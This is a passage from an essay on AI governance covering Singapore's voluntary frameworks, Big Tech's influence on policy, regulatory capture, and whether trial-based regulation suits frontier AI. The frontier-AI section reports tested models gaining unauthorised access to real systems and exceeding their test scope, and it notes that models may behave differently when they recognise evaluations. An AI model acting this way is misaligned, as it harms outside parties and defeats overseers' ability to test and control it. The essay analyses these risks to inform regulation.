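Singapore's record is weakest on social and ethical questions, where Pande and Taeihagh see "room for further developments". One social question is unemployment among taxi and private-hire drivers, which Li and colleagues list as a possible effect of automation. The two officials and the newspaper correspondent they interviewed did not regard automation as a major concern. The correspondent explained that the technology was still at the pilot stage. That reason is odd in terms of anticipatory governance, because a government has the most time to prepare during the pilot stage.

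Relying on trials may explain some of the neglect. A trial with a few cars can reveal that they brake too late, but it can't show how thousands of them would affect drivers' wages, and a stop button doesn't help a driver who has lost his job. Accident data also can't settle ethical questions, such as whether a lonely patient should get a robot instead of a visitor. A government that learns mainly from trials will therefore tend to learn about safety, and it needs other methods, such as labour-market forecasts and public consultation, to address employment and ethics.

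### Guidance for AI, law for everything around it

Taeihagh's recommendations differ in places from the Singapore government's current AI policy. The government published its Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, in January 2019. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems against 11 principles such as fairness and safety, and in May 2024 it added a companion framework for generative AI (Harjani, 2025). In July 2025 it introduced a Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where companies can test their systems against governance standards.

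In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, Singapore's media and technology regulator, published a framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data and to choose points at which a human must approve its actions. In May 2026 the regulator added guidance on systems of several agents and agents supplied by third parties, which *Law at the Speed of AI* discusses (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026).

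Binding laws cover many related issues. The data protection act applies to personal data that an AI system uses, the Road Traffic Act applies to self-driving cars, and a 2024 law bans deepfakes of election candidates during campaigns. Public agencies must also follow the government's internal technology rules, known as IM8. A private company doesn't break the law by ignoring the framework for agents, but it may break the law if its agent leaks customers' data.

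The Lee Kuan Yew School writes that these AI initiatives "echo the AV playbook" of sandboxes, standards and collaboration. They do resemble it, but they lack two crucial legal requirements. A company needed permission to test a self-driving car on the road, and it had to keep a human driver until the authority was satisfied. A company needs no comparable permit to release an AI agent, and human supervision of agents is only advised.

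*A Difficult Act to Maintain*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Singapore's light touch as "a political and economic settlement" that helps capital and technology flow through the country. A small economy that depends on foreign technology companies has reason to avoid driving them away. This also makes the model harder to copy, since a large market such as the EU can impose stricter conditions with less risk that companies will leave.

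Taeihagh's proposals with Pande would require more from the law. Liability is the clearest example, because voluntary guidance cannot settle who must compensate a victim. Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that technical protocols can establish that an agent was authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. If an agent supplied by one company and instructed by another wrongly cancels a patient's operation, both companies can consult the Singapore framework on how to supervise it, but a court will still have to decide which of them pays.

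## Company power and frontier AI: where a light touch may fail

Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary. In 2021 Taeihagh wrote that self-regulation alone "could be insufficient and even undesirable". Companies may ignore voluntary rules, and he also worried about who writes them. Technology companies lobby on AI policy, and governments invite them to join the expert groups that advise on it.

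Citing Guihot and colleagues, Taeihagh warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. Capture can happen without bribery, because a ministry that wants to regulate language models needs advice from people who understand them, and many of those people work for the companies. Their advice may be honest and still reflect what their employers consider normal. Taeihagh adds that companies could use the opacity of their algorithms to justify a large role in regulation, and that many of the resulting choices escape public scrutiny.

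The 2021 passage mostly summarises other scholars' work. Taeihagh later developed his own account with Shaleen Khanal, a colleague in Singapore, and Hongzhou Zhang of Nanyang Technological University.

### How companies shape policy

In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (2024), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh use the "multiple streams framework", which the American political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984 to explain why governments suddenly act on an issue they have neglected for years. Kingdon distinguished three streams that run through the political system independently and at the same time, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains. The problem stream contains the conditions people have come to see as problems. The policy stream contains the solutions that officials, academics and consultants have worked out. The politics stream covers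 the national mood, interest groups and changes of government. Change becomes likely when the three meet in a "policy window", which may soon close. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" are people who invest time and reputation in a proposal and try to join the streams while the window is open.

Suppose a civil servant has had an unused draft law on hospital data for six years. Then hackers publish 40,000 patients' records, and a new health minister wants to look decisive. The draft becomes law within months. The draft, the leak and the minister's appointment came about independently, so no single interest controlled the outcome.

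Khanal and colleagues argue that large technology companies, or "Big Tech", undermine this independence because they are active in all three streams. In the problem stream, according to their poster about the paper, the companies hire leading researchers, fund more and more academic work and sponsor journalism, so the people who might identify a problem with the technology may depend on them for money. DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* gives the example of Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher who had warned about the risks of new AI models. She says Google fired her in 2020, while Google said she had resigned.

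In the policy stream, the companies own much of the digital infrastructure, which makes their products cheap and convenient solutions. A city that already keeps its records on Microsoft's servers, for example, will find it easier to add a Microsoft chatbot than to commission its own. In the politics stream, the companies pay lobbyists, finance political actors and hire former officials. Khanal and colleagues add a "technology stream" centred on Big Tech, in which companies use their control of the technology mainly to serve themselves. Khanal and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT accelerated the concentration of power.

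In a second paper, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh call such companies "super policy entrepreneurs". A super policy entrepreneur is active in all the streams, at every stage from setting the agenda to evaluating the results, and in many policy areas at once. An oil company lobbies mostly about energy, whereas Alphabet, Google's parent company, has interests in schools, hospitals, advertising and defence. The paper presents the term as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model that real companies only approximate.

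Taeihagh said in the August 2026 NUS feature that he and his colleagues had expected more clashes between these companies and governments. Instead, they found a growing "symbiosis" as governments came to rely on AI tools for their own work. He also noted that AI-related capital spending drove roughly half of America's real economic growth in the first half of 2025. A government that depends on an industry for both growth and its own working tools has good reasons to regulate it lightly. In *Public-Private Powerplays in Generative AI Era* (2024), the same three scholars add that Washington has to balance regulating these companies against working with them to win the AI race with China.

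Much of this evidence shows how hard the companies try, which is a poor measure of how much they achieve. A company may spend heavily on lobbying because it is losing, and the EU passed its AI Act despite years of lobbying. Khanal and colleagues accept that politics and institutions limit what super policy entrepreneurs can do. This makes their claim more plausible but harder to test, because both a company's victories and its defeats are consistent with it. The best evidence would be cases where researchers could trace a government's rule change to a company.

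Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), get somewhat closer to this. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. They also discuss Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral. But they say they did not measure how much capture occurs, and their categories are broad. One of the two most common categories covers breaches and contentious readings of existing law, such as copyright, and a company can break the law without any regulatory capture.

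A recent American episode fits the framework well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked AI regulation bill drafted by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He thinks the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and that it might have been no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company that drafts its own regulation puts a finished solution into the policy stream. Here the leak also exposed the draft to criticism, the kind of constraint Khanal and colleagues have in mind.

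Taeihagh wants governments to involve the public much more widely, because he thinks a few technical experts dominate the debate. He also wants smaller countries to negotiate with the companies as regional blocs, since a developing country that depends on a company's services has little bargaining power alone. Both proposals are sensible but modest, given how much influence he attributes to the companies. If companies shape research, journalism and the range of available solutions, they will also shape the views people bring to a public consultation.

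Company power is also a problem for adaptive governance. Every revision of a rule gives companies another chance to lobby, and newspapers that covered the original vote will probably ignore later reviews of an annex. Sandboxes and jointly written guidelines also have officials and companies working closely together for months. In 2021 Taeihagh cited Leiser and Murray on the need for "ongoing assessment of the balance of power" in hybrid governance, and adaptive governance needs the same assessment.

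### Five assumptions behind learning by trial

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, raises a different objection, which would hold even if every regulator were incorruptible. Learning by trial works well under these assumptions:

1. Someone notices the errors.
2. The errors affect only the people and places in the trial.
3. The government can undo the damage or at least stop it.
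4. The regulator can judge the results.
5. The regulator has legal power over the developer.

Singapore's trials of self-driving cars roughly met all five. If a car braked too late, a safety driver would notice, the damage would be confined to one road, and the authority could withdraw the permit.

Errors in frontier AI can be much harder to see. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth, from January, which the company discovered only in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit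 that evaluates AI risks. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. But a regulator without access to the transcripts would have had to rely on Anthropic to find and report all four incidents.

Errors in a trial can also affect people outside it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default. It learned from its mistake and changed its practice, as Taeihagh would want under adaptive governance, but only after the model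 had affected people outside the test.

Some damage is permanent. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once thousands of people have downloaded them or a foreign intelligence service has stolen them. A sunset clause cannot retrieve those copies either. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately.

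Even experts find the results hard to judge, partly because they depend on the company for evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report as evidence, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

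Even with better access, specialists can be unsure whether a model has reached a risk threshold. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In a May 2026 review, METR had found that an earlier report did not adequately support the company's conclusion about the same kind of risk. Most ministries have neither such specialists nor such access.

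Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the years before 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. A clean result in a sandbox would then be weak evidence of how a model behaves outside it.

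Most governments have little power over the developers, who are mainly in the United States and China. Singapore can keep an unsafe car off its roads, but it cannot easily inspect how a Californian company trains a model or uses it internally. Internal use matters because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has heard of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR could not have compelled the four companies to take part. In the August 2026 feature, Taeihagh suggests a "minimum viable agreement" between the major powers on the most dangerous uses of AI. This is aimed at the right problem, though rivalry between those powers makes an agreement hard to reach as well as necessary.

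Some of the five assumptions matter more than others. A regulator that cannot judge a result can hire better staff and repeat the test, but if the damage is irreversible, it learns of the problem too late to fix it. The objection is strongest when an error is both hard to see and impossible to undo. It is much weaker against trials of a chatbot that answers questions about rent, so it limits where governments can rely on trials but does not refute adaptive governance as a whole.

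It also goes beyond what Taeihagh set out to discuss. His 2021 article was about narrow AI and only remarked that more general systems might follow. In 2025 he listed "control challenges" among the risks of generative AI. ANZSOG explains that AI systems differ in how autonomous they are, so some can be harder than others to bring back under control during a malfunction. That concern is much narrower than the worry that a model might resist its developers or help someone make a biological weapon, and it is not evidence of a view on AI catastrophe.

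### Proof of safety before release

Taeihagh's 2025 special issue contains a more demanding proposal, *When code isn't law* by Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025). They start from a premise very similar to his, that the behaviour of deep learning systems emerges from training and nobody can directly check it against a regulation. But they reach a different conclusion, that governments should adapt the model used in aviation and nuclear power, where legislators successfully delegated oversight to expert agencies. They propose a consolidated authority, licences, compulsory disclosure of training data, formal verification of system behaviour and the capacity to intervene rapidly. In the meantime, they want governments to contain the risks of today's opaque models and support research into designs that developers can prove safe.

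The best argument for licensing is that it puts the burden of proof on the company. The company has to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, so gaps in the evidence count against release, whereas light-touch regulation allows release until someone shows that the model is dangerous. This matters most when one mistake could be irreversible. Licensing also deals with information asymmetry better than a voluntary code does, because a company that wants a licence has to reveal what it knows.

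*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies the approval of aircraft designs, the staged approval of drugs and the accident-prevention requirements for nuclear plants as American precedents. It also warns that licensing AI models could face legal challenges under administrative law, the Fourteenth Amendment and the First Amendment, which protects speech.

The drug precedent is closer to Taeihagh's approach than it looks, because it allows learning by trial under a default of "no". A company gives a new drug to a few dozen people, then to hundreds, then to thousands, and needs evidence at each stage to continue. Singapore's self-driving permits worked in much the same way. A frontier model could go first to a small group of vetted users, with wider release depending on the results, but staged release would not help with dangers that arise inside the company.

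Formal verification is the weakest part of the proposal because a mathematical proof of safety needs an exact definition of "safe". Railway engineers can specify that two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track, but nobody has an equally exact definition of "does not help anyone hurt people". For now, a licensing agency would have to rely on the kind of evidence that left METR unsure whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold.

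Companies can also capture the expert agencies that regulate them. The American aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A large AI company can afford the paperwork for a licence more easily than a start-up can, so licensing might strengthen the companies whose power worries Taeihagh. A licensing agency would need independent staff and would need to publish its reasons for each decision.

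### Who decides what the technology is for

Inga Ulnicane, a scholar of technology policy, thinks experts already have too much control. In *Governance fix?* (2024), she studied early international efforts to govern generative AI by the G7, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Summit. She found that they dealt mainly with managing risks, paid little attention to what the technology is for and gave the public a small role, an approach she calls a "governance fix". In a summary of the article, *Governance fix for generative AI?*, she compares it to a "technological fix", in which engineers offer a quick technical solution to a complicated social problem. In a governance fix, experts likewise treat governance as something they can design quickly without asking what people want.

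Ulnicane's criticism applies to a well-run sandbox too. Suppose a school district tests a chatbot that marks essays and finds that it agrees with teachers 95% of the time. The district now knows that the chatbot is accurate, but not whether pupils will write less carefully when no person reads their essays, or whether parents want essays marked this way. A trial usually begins after someone has decided that the product is worth having, and Ulnicane wants the public to take part in that decision. She thinks governments have a special role here because power over generative AI is concentrated in a few companies.

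Taeihagh has accepted part of this, since his 2025 framework calls for participation. But participation can mean asking the public to comment on a draft, which is much less than letting them decide whether to go ahead. Ulnicane's approach is also limited. A citizens' assembly can decide whether a city should use AI in its schools, but it cannot find out whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, which takes technical tests and perhaps secrecy about the details. The public could still decide how much risk is acceptable and what benefits would justify it.

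### Binding rules that can change

Adaptive governance need not mean a light touch. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, regard soft law as useful for testing ideas but "not sufficient". They want governments to set binding minimum safety standards based on current knowledge and improve them as knowledge grows. Permanent committees inside government would review the technology with outside experts, and the law would provide a shorter procedure for adopting their recommendations.

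They concede four weaknesses:

- Rapid changes can leave loopholes and weaken oversight, so they suggest reviews by independent boards.
- Speed can crowd out careful analysis, so they would build in fixed periods for study and public consultation.
- Frequent changes make it hard for companies to plan, which a published timetable could ease.
- Industry may capture the process. Their discussion of this weakness turns to whether AI systems might one day influence their own regulation, and it offers little protection against ordinary lobbying.

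They also describe government as a "facilitator and convenor", "not as the ultimate judge". This role fits badly with binding standards, because somebody has to decide whether a company has met them.

Their best argument against fixed rules is that such rules can fail too. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra obligations, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in two years, so an equally capable model would escape the presumption. Reuel and Undheim add that companies may train models to just below the line.

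They are wrong, however, that the Act contains no way to update the threshold. Article 51 lets the European Commission amend it as the technology changes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. But these powers, like the Act's procedure for adding high-risk uses, support their general case for binding rules that can change.

Who does the revising also matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 includes updated versions of the company's own thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be well founded, since early thresholds are often crude. But a company that can change the thresholds it has to meet is still regulating itself, however often it updates them.

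For the most dangerous systems, a revisable rule could be quick to tighten and slow to relax. A regulator could have the power to suspend a model within a day on reasonable suspicion. To end the suspension, the company would have to supply evidence that independent evaluators could check. False alarms would be expensive, and a regulator that depends on the company's own warnings might still act too late.
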